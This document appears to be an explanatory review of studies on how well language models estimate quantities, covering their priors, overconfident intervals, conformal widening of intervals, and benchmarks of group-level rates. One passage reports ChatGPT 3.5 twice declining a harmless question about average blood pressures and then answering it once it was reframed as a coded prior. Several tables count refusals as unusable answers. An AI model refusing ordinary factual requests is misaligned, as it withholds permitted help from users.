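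### Too high and too sure

Whether a prior helps therefore depends on its stated uncertainty as well as its error. To test calibration, Renda and colleagues cut each stated distribution into four parts of equal probability. The true value should fall in each part 25% of the time. For every model, it fell in the lowest part more often than that, so the models tended to overestimate. On company funding, the true value fell too often in both the lowest and the highest part, so the distributions were also too narrow.

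Measuring the errors in standard deviations leads to a similar conclusion. If a model's normal curves were calibrated, 80% of true values would fall within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean and 95% within two. Even for the best models, the range had to extend up to two standard deviations to include 80% of true values on salaries and health, and three on funding. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) later tested models' stated 95% intervals on similar questions.

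On health questions, models were largely more confident where they were more accurate. This makes their overconfidence matter less, because users can discard the vague answers. The relationship did not hold reliably for salaries and funding, and Renda and colleagues call it weak overall. So even if a model's confident health estimates deserve some trust, its confident funding estimates may not.

Renda and colleagues varied GPT-4o's temperature, o4-mini's reasoning effort and both models' system prompts (standing instructions such as "you are a helpful assistant"), and found negligible effects on accuracy and calibration. The way they asked for the distribution affected calibration but not accuracy. GPT-4o was best calibrated when it gave quantiles, and o4-mini when it gave the parameters directly. In both cases, the better method produced wider distributions. Any widening would improve calibration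 if the models were overconfident everywhere, so the improvement does not show that either method made a model's confidence a better guide to which of its estimates were accurate.

Zou and Liu found that averaging 20 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave coefficients no closer to the truth than a single answer. The errors of different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and this held across rewordings of the question and between Google's and Anthropic's models. Treating 20 such answers as independent estimates will therefore produce a very narrow distribution around a wrong value.

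### Priors from models and from human experts

Statisticians have long interviewed experts to obtain priors. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could provide them instead. In an earlier study, six psychology researchers had described the effect sizes and correlations typical of their fields. Selby and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Mistral 7B and other models.

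The models disagreed with one another, as the researchers had. For the difference between two groups, most models centered their priors on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 used 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the researchers'. GPT-4 gave a symmetrical hump, and the others gave "bathtub" curves, which put most of their probability near the two ends of the scale. These curves implausibly imply that most correlations in psychology are either negligible or nearly perfect. Telling a model to play an expert in a particular subfield made no noticeable difference. The comparison included no true values to check the priors against, so it cannot show whether the models or the researchers were more accurate.

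In a second experiment, Selby and colleagues tested confidence by asking models for beta priors on 25 proportions in fields from healthcare to marketing. The sum of a beta prior's two parameters, a + b, is the number of observations the prior is treated as worth, like k above. GPT models consistently gave priors with a higher sum than Llama models did, and Mistral 7B sometimes set a at 1,000 or more. The differences between models were larger than the differences between topics, so a narrow prior may reflect which model produced it more than how much is known about the subject.

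In the third experiment, Selby and colleagues could check the models' answers against real data. The language models gave distributions for daily temperature and rainfall in December in 25 cities, and the researchers counted how many days of real records a simple statistical model needed to predict the weather better than the language model. Often it needed only two, the minimum for estimating a spread, so in those cases the language model's prior added essentially no useful information. Priors for large cities were slightly better, perhaps because people write more about them, but those for English-speaking countries were not clearly better. The task was harder than OpenEstimate in one respect, because the model had to estimate both the average and how much individual days vary.

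Language models sometimes give a number only when asked for a prior. *Had Enough of Experts?*, a workshop version of the paper by Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues, reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT 3.5 twice declined to give average blood pressures for people with various health conditions. When asked instead for a prior on a random person's systolic blood pressure, written as a line of code, it immediately gave a normal distribution with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 10.

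### How far the results reach

Renda and colleagues acknowledge that their true values come from finite samples, but the way they select questions adds to this problem. If a group's real average equals the overall average, its sample average will differ from the overall average by more than one standard error about a third of the time by chance. If that difference also exceeds 5%, the question stays in, and a model that gives the real average is marked wrong. This is most likely with small groups. The five-sample estimates are not affected in the same way, since they come from the same data as the "true" value.

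The comparisons may also make the models look better than they are. The benchmark's baselines all combine a small sample with a nearly flat prior, and none simply uses the average for the whole population. Suppose all adults average 80 kg and a certain group averages 86 kg. An estimator that ignores the group and answers "80 kg" is off by 6 kg, which is less than the typical 7 kg error of an estimate based on five people. A model could beat a small-sample baseline on many health questions this way without using the conditions.

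Results on opinion surveys suggest that models' estimates can get the direction of a group's difference right and still lose accuracy by getting its size wrong. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' estimates for demographic groups with a baseline that uses no demographic information and stays at the center of the survey's results. The models' estimates were more accurate than this baseline in only 7 of 164 combinations, even though they captured at least some of the differences between groups in 134 of the 164.

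The results are also limited because the datasets cover only three subjects, two of them American health and business, and the models had to work from memory. A current model with web access and the ability to run code could download the public NHANES files and compute many of the averages exactly. OpenEstimate measures how well a model can estimate without looking up the data, which is a narrower question than how well an AI system can answer with every tool available.

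All of the models in the study are also out of date, and the closest evidence on newer ones comes from related tasks. Zou and Liu collected 1,434 New York home sales from May and June 2026, too recent for the model to have seen, and asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite how features of a home affect its price. With 20 sales as data, the model's prior cut prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard prior centered on zero, but with 100 sales it had no advantage. On 18 other prediction problems with 20 data points each, the model's prior clearly helped on six, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and clearly hurt on four, by 8.8% to 57%. The benefit may look smaller than in OpenEstimate partly because Zou and Liu compared the model with a stronger baseline than OpenEstimate's nearly flat prior.

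*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 could estimate the differences between a group's answers and the national result in recent opinion surveys. Where a group's answers differed from the national figure, the models gave exactly the national figure 14% to 20% of the time, partly because they answered in whole percentages. When their estimates did differ from the national figure, the difference was in the right direction 87% to 88% of the time. Their estimated distributions were off by about 6 percentage points in total, compared with 6.8 points for a statistical model based on demographics.

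## Intervals that are too narrow

A model's 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, even on topics where its estimates are poor, because it can give a very wide range. Coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, therefore measures how well the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors, which matters to anyone deciding whether an estimate is good enough to act on.

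### Guessing the power of ten

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested intervals on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of something nobody has counted. Their benchmark, FermiEval, takes its questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and every answer is a power of ten. For example, it would take about 10¹³ pennies to cover Pennsylvania. They used 500 questions to fit corrections and another 500 for testing.

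The main models were small and cheap: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, which the paper calls Grok 3 mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another. The models had to give two whole numbers, L and U, such that the answer lay between 10ᴸ and 10ᵁ with a stated probability. Requiring whole numbers should raise coverage slightly, because a careful estimator would round L down and U up.

Averaged across models, the 99% intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence made little difference. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

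| Stated level | Coverage of the intervals it wrote | Coverage of intervals built from next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, Epstein and colleagues took the model's next-token probability for each possible exponent and added up the most likely exponents until their total probability reached the stated level. This brought coverage much closer to the target without using any known answers, but at 90% these intervals scored worse overall than the ones the model wrote.

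The misses were also large. Epstein and colleagues graded the intervals with an interval score, which adds the width of each interval to a penalty for missing. For intervals stated at 99% confidence, the penalty is 200 points for every power of ten between the interval and the true value. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 238, which implies that its misses were off by more than three powers of ten on average, a factor of over 1,000. A few extreme answers may account for much of that.

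### Beliefs with the tails cut off

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain why a model's 99% intervals would contain the true value no more often than its 90% intervals. In their account, everything the model knows about a question supports a full distribution of possible answers, but each time it is asked, it works with only a random slice of that distribution and treats the slice as the whole.

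If the slice runs from the 20th to the 85th percentile, it holds 65% of the probability. The model's "95% interval" is then the middle 95% of the slice, or roughly the 22nd to the 83rd percentile of the full distribution. If β is the share of probability in the slice and the full distribution is well calibrated, then

coverage = β × stated level

With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5% at a stated 90%, 61.8% at 95% and 64.4% at 99%, and it could not exceed 65% at any stated level. GPT-4o-mini's results are fairly close to these figures, given a sampling error of about two percentage points on 500 questions, but they don't show the steady rise the formula implies. The match is also weak evidence because the value of β comes from the level where coverage stalled.

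Written reasoning could make a model's intervals too narrow. Once a model has written down one set of assumptions, such as the size of a soup can and the volume of a pool, its answer depends on them, and its interval may leave out answers it would have reached from other assumptions.

A more mundane explanation is that the model gives much the same interval whatever percentage the prompt contains. Asking each question many times would help distinguish the two explanations. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their theory, the 2.5th percentile of all the lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of all the upper bounds recover the correct 95% interval. If the model instead repeats much the same interval, the pooled interval will stay too narrow. Epstein and colleagues report no experiment testing this.

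Larger models do adjust their intervals to the stated confidence level. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked for intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about events reported between September 2025 and January 2026. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wider intervals at 95% than at 80%, but not by enough, and the gap between stated and actual coverage grew as the stated level rose. This supports the idea that models neglect especially the tails. If their errors followed a bell curve and every interval were 30% too narrow, the gap would instead shrink from 17 percentage points at 80% to 12 at 95%.

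### Four hundred questions about populations

FermiEval's questions are puzzles, and its models were weak even for 2025. In April 2026, Luka Hobor and colleagues at the University of Zagreb published *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, which tested eleven models on 400 questions about real populations. They drew 100 questions from each of four datasets: personality tests by country, the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, international figures on conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and Glassdoor job data. They computed the answers from raw data, as in OpenEstimate.

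Each model gave a point estimate and a 95% interval. Nine of the models could reason before answering, and Hobor and colleagues ran these at low, medium and high effort where the model allowed it. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and effort level. Average coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

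The table shows the share of answers that were unusable, mostly refusals or requests for clarification, and the median error as a percentage of the true value.

| Model | Unusable, low effort | Unusable, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0.0% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.0% | 8.5% | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
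| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5% | 10.2% | 79.6% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.5% | 22.2% | 76.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.0% | 14.2% | 88.8% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |

Among each company's models, the larger ones generally had smaller errors, though the two Gemini models had similar errors at high effort. Size doesn't explain all the differences between models. GPT-4.1, an older model without separate reasoning, had a median error of 38.7%, about the same as GPT-5.2 at high effort and half that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

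Overconfidence is milder on some other tasks. Qin and Andriushchenko tested eleven models that could search a collection of news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals contained the true value most often, 79.1% of the time, followed by 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and, in last place, 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000.

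Newer models still give intervals that are too narrow. *CausalDS* (2026) gave twelve models datasets to analyse and asked for 95% intervals for the average effect of a treatment. GPT-6 Astra's intervals contained the true effect only 46% of the time. Across all the models, 72% of the intervals that missed were centered close to the truth but were too narrow. Coverage fell from 79% with clean data to 29% when the data contained only a very poor stand-in for the variable of interest.

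### Effort, missing answers and web search

DeepSeek-Reasoner's median error rose from 5.9% at low effort to 24.2% at high effort, but at low effort it answered only about 45 of the 400 questions. It usually reached its 2,000-token limit while still reasoning and returned no answer, and the questions it did finish were probably easier. Gemini 3 Pro's small decline is suspect for the same reason. A fair comparison of effort levels would score only the questions that a model answered at every level.

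Most of GPT-5.2's improvement came between low and medium effort, where its median error fell from 70.6% to 39.0%. Missing answers can't easily explain this, since it left a similar share of questions unanswered at every effort level. Claude Opus 4.5, which answered nearly every question, hardly changed. Across all the reasoning models together, Hobor and colleagues found no significant trend in error or coverage as effort increased, although intervals widened relative to the estimates.

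Effort helped more in Qin and Andriushchenko's test. With background information in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro improved by two to three points. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Effort may have helped more here because the background information gave the models something to reason about. When a model has to estimate an obscure average from memory, more thinking may not supply the missing facts.

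In a small trial, giving models web search made their answers worse overall. Hobor and colleagues describe giving search to six models and report results for four, on up to 25 questions from each dataset, at low effort. Answers with search were closer to the truth than answers without it only 39.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose by 77%. GPT-5.2's fell by about half, but that comparison used only 32 questions, too few to rule out chance. Search did the most harm on the US health questions, where it improved the answer only a quarter of the time.

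Hobor and colleagues suggest that search disrupts models that already know the subject well. Another reason may be that they deliberately chose questions whose answers were hard to find in print. A search for the smoking rate of a narrow group will often return the rate for a broader group or a different year, and a model that adopts the published figure can be less accurate than if it had kept its own guess. In *QuantSightBench*, where news articles could be directly relevant to the answer, retrieval generally improved coverage, especially for weaker models.

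### Too low here, too high there

On US health questions that asked for a percentage, the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues conclude that models default to low numbers when they are unsure how common something is. The models were closer to the truth than a constant guess of 50% only 60.9% of the time on these questions. The constant guess is also easy to beat on rare conditions, because if the true share is 10%, any answer below 50% is closer.

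The models in OpenEstimate tended to overestimate instead, even though its health questions came from the same round of the same survey. The two results can both be right, since OpenEstimate's models were older, many of its health questions asked for averages instead of shares, and it tested for overestimation using the models' whole distributions, not just their typical answers. Models could plausibly overestimate average cholesterol and underestimate how many people have ever smoked. It would be a mistake to assume that language models err in one direction, or to lower every estimate because OpenEstimate's models tended to overestimate.

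### What the questions meant

In one question, Hobor and colleagues ask what percentage of people from Germany are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", a personality trait that covers being organized and dependable. The correct answer depends on a cutoff score that the question leaves out. If scores follow a bell curve, 16% of people score more than one standard deviation above the average, 7% more than one and a half, and 2% more than two. Two people who knew the data perfectly could therefore give answers as different as 16% and 2%.

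Unclear wording in the personality questions, a quarter of the test, could explain only part of the low coverage. Even if the model with the best result, 44%, missed all of them for this reason, it would have covered about 59% of the other 300 questions, still far below 95%. Someone who is unsure what "extremely high" means should also give a wider interval or ask. Many models did ask, which Hobor and colleagues call appropriate, though they had to count such replies as invalid.

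The phrase "95% confidence interval", which the prompt used, may be a bigger source of confusion. In a published survey, the confidence interval beside a percentage describes sampling error. With 1,000 respondents and a result of 40%, it runs from about 37% to 43%. A model trained on thousands of such reports might give the interval that would usually appear beside the figure, rather than one that reflects its own uncertainty. This reading doesn't fit FermiEval's questions, and coverage there was around 60%. Nobody has tested this explanation on Hobor and colleagues' questions, but rewording the prompt would be an easy way to do so.

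### Widening intervals with known answers

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, a user can measure by how much and widen them. Conformal prediction is a way of doing this with a guarantee, and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe. The version that Hobor and colleagues used works like this:

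1. Ask the model some questions whose answers are known, and record its estimates and intervals.
2. For each question, divide the error by the width of the interval. If the model says 82 kg with an interval of 80 to 84 kg, and the truth is 88 kg, the scaled error is 6/4 = 1.5.
3. Sort the n scaled errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, multiply n + 1 by 0.95, round up to a whole number k, and call the k-th smallest scaled error q.
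4. For a new question, extend the interval by q times its original width on each side of the estimate.

Suppose there are 30 known answers, with 28 scaled errors below 1.2, one of 1.8 and one of 3.0. Since 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, q is the largest of the 30 scaled errors, 3.0. A new estimate of 80 kg with an interval of 79 to 81 kg becomes 80 ± 3.0 × 2, or 74 to 86 kg. Without the worst question, q would have been 1.8 and the interval 76.4 to 83.6 kg. A single bad answer can therefore set the width of every future interval. q becomes the second-largest error only when there are 39 known answers.

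The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. With 19 known answers and one new question of the same kind, the new question's scaled error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. An interval that stretches as far as the largest known error will therefore contain the new answer at least 95% of the time. With 18 known answers, the chance of failure is 1 in 19, which is more than 5%. With fewer than 19 known answers, only an interval that includes every possible value can guarantee 95% coverage, as Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*. Their method adds synthetic data to a small set of known answers and lets the user set a lower minimum coverage, such as 80%.

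Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 known answers for each combination of model and subject. Fifteen is too few for a 95% guarantee, since it supports a guarantee of at most 15/16, or 93.75%. In their test, they set aside 30% of the answers in each dataset, which is 30 answers if the model answered all 100 questions and fewer if it refused some.

The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of known answers. By a formula from Angelopoulos and Bates, true coverage after fitting on 30 answers averages about 97%, but it falls below 95% about one time in five and below 90% about one time in 25. Coverage varies less with more known answers. According to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023), 1,806 known answers are needed for a 95% chance that coverage is within one percentage point of 95%.

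The method worked in both tests. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset. Epstein and colleagues used a different version, which extends both ends of every interval by the same number of powers of ten, and fitted it on their 500 spare questions. This brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. The interval score improved by about 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

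Hobor and colleagues found that q was typically between 2 and 5, which they describe as making intervals two to five times as wide. But in their formula the new interval extends q original widths to each side, so it is four to ten times as wide.

### What wider intervals cannot fix

Conformal prediction does not change the point estimate. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of Americans have some condition, with an interval of 15% to 21%, and the truth is 40%. With q = 4, the interval becomes 18 ± 24, or -6% to 42%. This barely contains the truth, and it extends equally far below the estimate, even though the truth is above it. If a model's estimates are consistently too high or too low, it is better to shift them with a different kind of correction before applying conformal prediction.

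Widening also doesn't help a user judge which estimates to trust. Conformal prediction multiplies the model's interval widths, so it is useful only if the model gives wider intervals on questions that are harder for it. All the models in *QuantSightBench* did this to some extent. If a model's widths were unrelated to its errors, conformal prediction would still deliver 95% coverage, but some accurate estimates would get needlessly wide intervals and some poor ones would get narrow intervals.

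Coverage can also be right overall but wrong for a particular group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the intervals always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90%. A hospital that checks only the overall figure would miss the problem. Fixing it requires enough known answers from each group, and those are scarcest for the small, unusual groups where a model's estimate would be most useful.

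The argument about ranks fails altogether if the new question differs in kind from the known ones. Someone who fits q on questions about average blood pressure has no guarantee for questions about company funding, where the models in OpenEstimate were more overconfident than on health. Switching models or rewriting the prompt also removes the guarantee, because the scaled errors came from the old model and prompt. The safe course is to collect known answers again and refit q.

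## Estimates of how common something is within a group

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) shows why conditional frequencies matter with the example of a woman who asks a language model how likely she is to have diabetes. She is 45, does not smoke, has a body mass index of 29 (overweight, but short of obese) and has been tired for weeks. The estimate should start from the base rate for women like her and then rise to account for her tiredness. If the base rate were 8% and lasting tiredness were twice as common among people with diabetes as among those without it, Bayes' rule would give 16/(16 + 92), or about 15%. A model that started from 20% would reach 33% by the same reasoning.

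One benchmark tests whether language models can accurately estimate how common something is within a group, and the scores were low. But earlier research with census data found that a model can be good at identifying who is at risk and still give inaccurate percentages.

### Good rankings, bad percentages

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, a software package that turns census records into questions for language models. In the main task, the prompt lists ten facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, and asks whether the person earned more than $50,000 that year. The paper tested 17 models on this task, using the records of 160,000 people.

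Ranking was measured with the AUC, the chance that a random person earning above $50,000 gets a higher score than a random person earning below it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error was measured separately.

| Model | AUC, next-token probabilities | Calibration error, next-token probabilities | AUC, stated probabilities | Calibration error, stated probabilities |
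|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B (instruction-tuned) | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

For comparison, a logistic regression (a simple statistical model) trained on 1.5 million census records had an AUC of 0.79 and a calibration error of 0.03. Most of the language models ranked people better than the logistic regression did, without using any of its training records. On another task, about moving house, they consistently ranked people worse than it did. XGBoost, a stronger statistical method, reached an AUC of 0.90 with almost no calibration error.

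In the most extreme case, Gemma 7B ranked people well, but 63% of its next-token probabilities fell on the wrong side of 50%, so random guessing would have classified more people correctly. Instruction tuning changed Llama 3 70B's probabilities a lot but barely affected its ranking. The base and tuned models both had an AUC of 0.86, but the base model's confidence was on average 7 points too low and the tuned model's was 22 points too high.

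On each of the five census tasks, at least one model was very well calibrated, but it was a different model each time. Someone without the census data would not have known which model to trust.

### Ten datasets and 169 tasks

Plečko and colleagues asked about many more subjects, using ten datasets on the US population's jobs and education, health, medical spending, drug use, household finances, political views, college degrees, occupations and arrests. Each task pairs an outcome with one or more conditions. Of the tasks, 75 have one condition, as in diabetes by age group, and the other 94 have two to five, as in cocaine use by age, sex and race. These 94 tasks come from only four of the datasets, and all have yes/no outcomes.

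For tasks with one condition, Plečko and colleagues calculate the true rates by counting survey respondents. For tasks with several conditions, many groups are too small for counts to give reliable rates, so they estimate the rates with a statistical model fitted to the survey. The tasks don't include the tired woman's exact question. Body mass index appears only on its own, and the 13 diabetes tasks with several conditions use age, sex, race, education and income.

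The score for a task runs from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an uninformed guess)

The error is the average gap between the model's percentages and the true ones, with larger groups counting for more. Negative scores become 0. For yes/no outcomes, the uninformed guess is either 50% for every group or 0% for every group (100% if more than half the population has the outcome), whichever does better. A model gets 100 if its error is no bigger than the survey's sampling noise, which Plečko and colleagues estimate by repeatedly resampling the data.

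Here is an invented example for diabetes by age:

| Age | Share of adults | True rate | Model A | Model B | Overall rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 50% | 4% | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| 45–64 | 30% | 16% | 20% | 32% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 26% | 30% | 52% | 12% |
| Average error (points) | | | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Score | | | 58 | 0 | 33 |

Answering 50% for every group would be off by 38 percentage points on average, and answering 0% would be off by 12. The smaller of these errors, 12 points, gets a score of zero. Model A's error is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 5 points, so its score is 100 × (1 − 5/12) = 58.

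Model B doubles every rate. Its estimates have the correct ratios between age groups, but it scores the same as a model that answers 0% for diabetes in every group. This happens with any outcome that fewer than half of people have, because doubling a rate and answering 0% are both off by the true rate. The score therefore combines accuracy about the overall level with accuracy about the pattern across groups, and an error in the level can remove all credit for the pattern.

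### The scores

Plečko and colleagues mainly tested open models, including Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4. When they read the answer off the next-token probabilities, the best average scores were 22 with one condition and 17 with several. (The first version of the work, from May 2025, had a best score of 28 with one condition.) When they asked the models for the probability in the prompt instead, the best averages rose to 41 and 33.

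The original prompts asked about one person, as in "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", and a model's answer about one person can be far from its estimate for the group. Changing the prompt raised scores on tasks with several conditions from 17 to 33 for Phi-4, from 13 to 33 for Gemma 3 27B and from 7 to 27 for Llama 3 70B, although Llama 3 8B got worse.

Two OpenAI models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better than the open models. To save money, Plečko and colleagues ran them on just 63 of the tasks with several conditions and asked only for stated probabilities. Neither matched a baseline that gives every group the overall population rate, as in the last column of the example. That baseline averaged 46 on tasks with several conditions.

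More conditions should make estimation harder. The statistician Charles Stone showed that the error in learning an unknown smooth relationship shrinks, at best, in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the amount of data and d is the number of variables. Halving the error then takes 8 times as much data with one variable and 128 times as much with five. Scores did not clearly fall as the number of conditions rose from two to five, but only three tasks had five conditions. Stone's result also describes the worst case, and learning takes far less data if, for example, the effects of age and income on diabetes roughly add together.

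Models scored poorly even on the 51 of 169 tasks that don't mention sex or race. Most scored slightly lower on the other 118, which might be because safety training makes a model less likely to give different rates for men and women, or for different races.

### Where the models did better

Scores were highest for arrests, college degrees, occupations and the census. Three of these four sources publish the exact percentages that the tasks require, so the models may have read them during training. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs that Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 had memorised the questions. They reasoned that memorised answers would have high scores and low entropy (probability concentrated on few answers), which would produce a negative correlation between score and entropy. They report no positive correlation, but that isn't evidence against memorisation. A model could also have learned the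 percentages from a published table without seeing the questions.

The gender makeup of an occupation may be easier to estimate than the rate of a disease. If 97% of the people in an occupation are men, a model that answers 100% is off by only 3 points, while one that answers 50% is off by 47. Stereotypes are enough to score well on that kind of question, but they are much less useful for telling whether 11% or 17% of a group has asthma.

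### Training and searching did not help much

Plečko and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the missing rates. They drew 2,500 people from the national drug-use survey and had Gemma 3 27B write a short story about each. One story describes Ethan, a 22-year-old bookstore worker with some college education who does not drink, smoke or use drugs. Across all the stories, the share of people who had tried marijuana or cocaine matched the share in the survey. The researchers trained the two models on the stories and tested them again on the same tasks.

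Scores based on next-token probabilities hardly changed. With stated probabilities, Llama 3 8B improved on six of the ten tasks with one condition and Mistral 7B improved on three, but both still scored zero on all 33 tasks with several conditions. A similar experiment using a national telephone survey on health had mixed results, including some large drops in scores.

There may have been too few stories. A sample of 2,500 people gives an overall rate to within about two points, but a group that makes up 2% of the population would appear in only 50 stories, and a rate based on 50 people has a standard error of up to 7 points. Even someone who read every story without error would therefore have estimated rates for small groups poorly.

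Plečko and colleagues chose not to train on the rates because they think that teaches facts instead of probabilistic knowledge. That distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants the right percentage, and training on rates can make estimates more accurate. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes an open model trained on more than 12 million published distributions of answers from groups in about 40 countries. On 278 held-out survey questions, its error was 12% lower than a demographic statistical model's and 19% lower than the error from using the national figure for every group. An earlier version, trained on less data, did not beat the statistical model. Nearly all the questions came from survey families in the training data, so the gains may not carry over to unfamiliar surveys.

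Plečko and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 web access on 11 tasks where it had scored zero without it, and it scored zero on all 11 again. Eight of the tasks were about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes, so this is closer to three tests than to eleven. The scale also doesn't show improvement when the error is still too large to score above zero. In the diabetes example, a model that cut its average error from 30 points to 13 would score zero both times.

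On some of these tasks, the baseline that scores zero may have been especially hard to beat. If about half of the respondents have tried marijuana, "50%" is a good guess for every group. If 92% have health insurance, answering "100%" for everyone is off by only 8 points. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 with web search did not beat those guesses, but search may still have improved its estimates.

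### Does a low score mean a model doesn't know?

The results of Plečko and colleagues don't support their sweeping conclusion that language models "do not contain knowledge on observational distributions". The models did better than uninformed guesses on average. Changing the prompt roughly doubled the best scores, so the models must already have had knowledge that the original prompt didn't bring out.

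The comparison with the population rate is harder to dismiss, but it is also unfair to the model. The baseline uses the true overall rate from the same survey that supplies the answers, while the model has to estimate both the overall rate and the differences between groups. For an outcome with an overall rate of 12%, a score of 46 corresponds to an average error of about 6.5 points and a score of 33 to about 8 points. A somewhat wrong estimate of the overall rate could easily add that 1.5-point difference, even if the model estimated the differences between groups well.

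The answer format also lowered the models' scores. The prompt offered 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty bands of 5 points each, such as 5–10%. Plečko and colleagues used the middle of the chosen band as the model's estimate. In the diabetes example, a model whose estimates were all exact would have to choose bands with midpoints of 2.5%, 17.5% and 27.5%. It would be off by 1.5 points in each group and score 88. The loss is larger for rarer outcomes, but it is still too small to explain most of the gap between 33 and 100, so the models' estimates were poor.

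Whatever the reason for the baseline's result, a user who could look up the national rate would have done better on these tasks, on average, by using it as the estimate for the group than by asking any of the models tested. The obvious next step is to give the model the national rate and ask only how the group differs from it.

In November 2026, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which are much stronger than any model in the original benchmark. On 2,145 group results from recent surveys, their estimates were off by 3.7 to 3.9 points, about a quarter less than the 5.1-point error from repeating the national figure. They also did slightly better than adding the group's last published difference from the national figure to the new national figure, which was off by 4.1 points. The author sells a competing model, so has no reason to overstate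 Claude's accuracy.

This is good evidence that current models contain some information about how groups differ. But 85% of these results came from questions that were also in earlier rounds of the surveys, so the models may have memorized some of the old gaps. The surveys were also European and covered different subjects from the American benchmark. The same models may therefore not be more accurate than the national rate when estimating how common diabetes is among 45-year-old women with a given body mass index.

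Simulating people one group at a time still works badly. *Population Fidelity* (September 2026) had models play survey respondents with a given country, age, education and other traits, then checked whether groups that resembled each other in the real survey also did so in the simulated one. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation, the median score was about 0.06. The models often produced differences between groups, but these didn't match the differences in the real survey. Most of the models were open ones with 31 billion parameters or fewer, and many were versions the researchers had retrained on German or Mexican survey answers, so this is weak evidence about the best models.

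Accuracy also depends on what is being estimated. *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports that simulated respondents preserve differences in people's circumstances but shrink or even reverse differences in their attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. If that pattern holds more widely, models should estimate rates of home ownership or health insurance more reliably than how common a political view is.

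### From wrong rates to wrong causes

Plečko and colleagues also argue that models with poor knowledge of rates can't be trusted on questions of cause and effect. They rely on a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three levels:

- Seeing: what share of patients who take a drug recover?
- Doing: what share would recover if every patient took it?
- Imagining: would this patient, who took the drug and recovered, have recovered without it?

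Elias Bareinboim, one of the benchmark's creators, proved with others that answers at the first level are not enough to answer questions at the other two without causal assumptions. For instance, people who take a drug may be sicker than those who don't, so comparing the two groups may not show the drug's effect. Plečko and colleagues stress that causal assumptions are not enough without the right rates either, so a model with wrong rates may still give wrong causal answers even if it understands perfectly what causes what.

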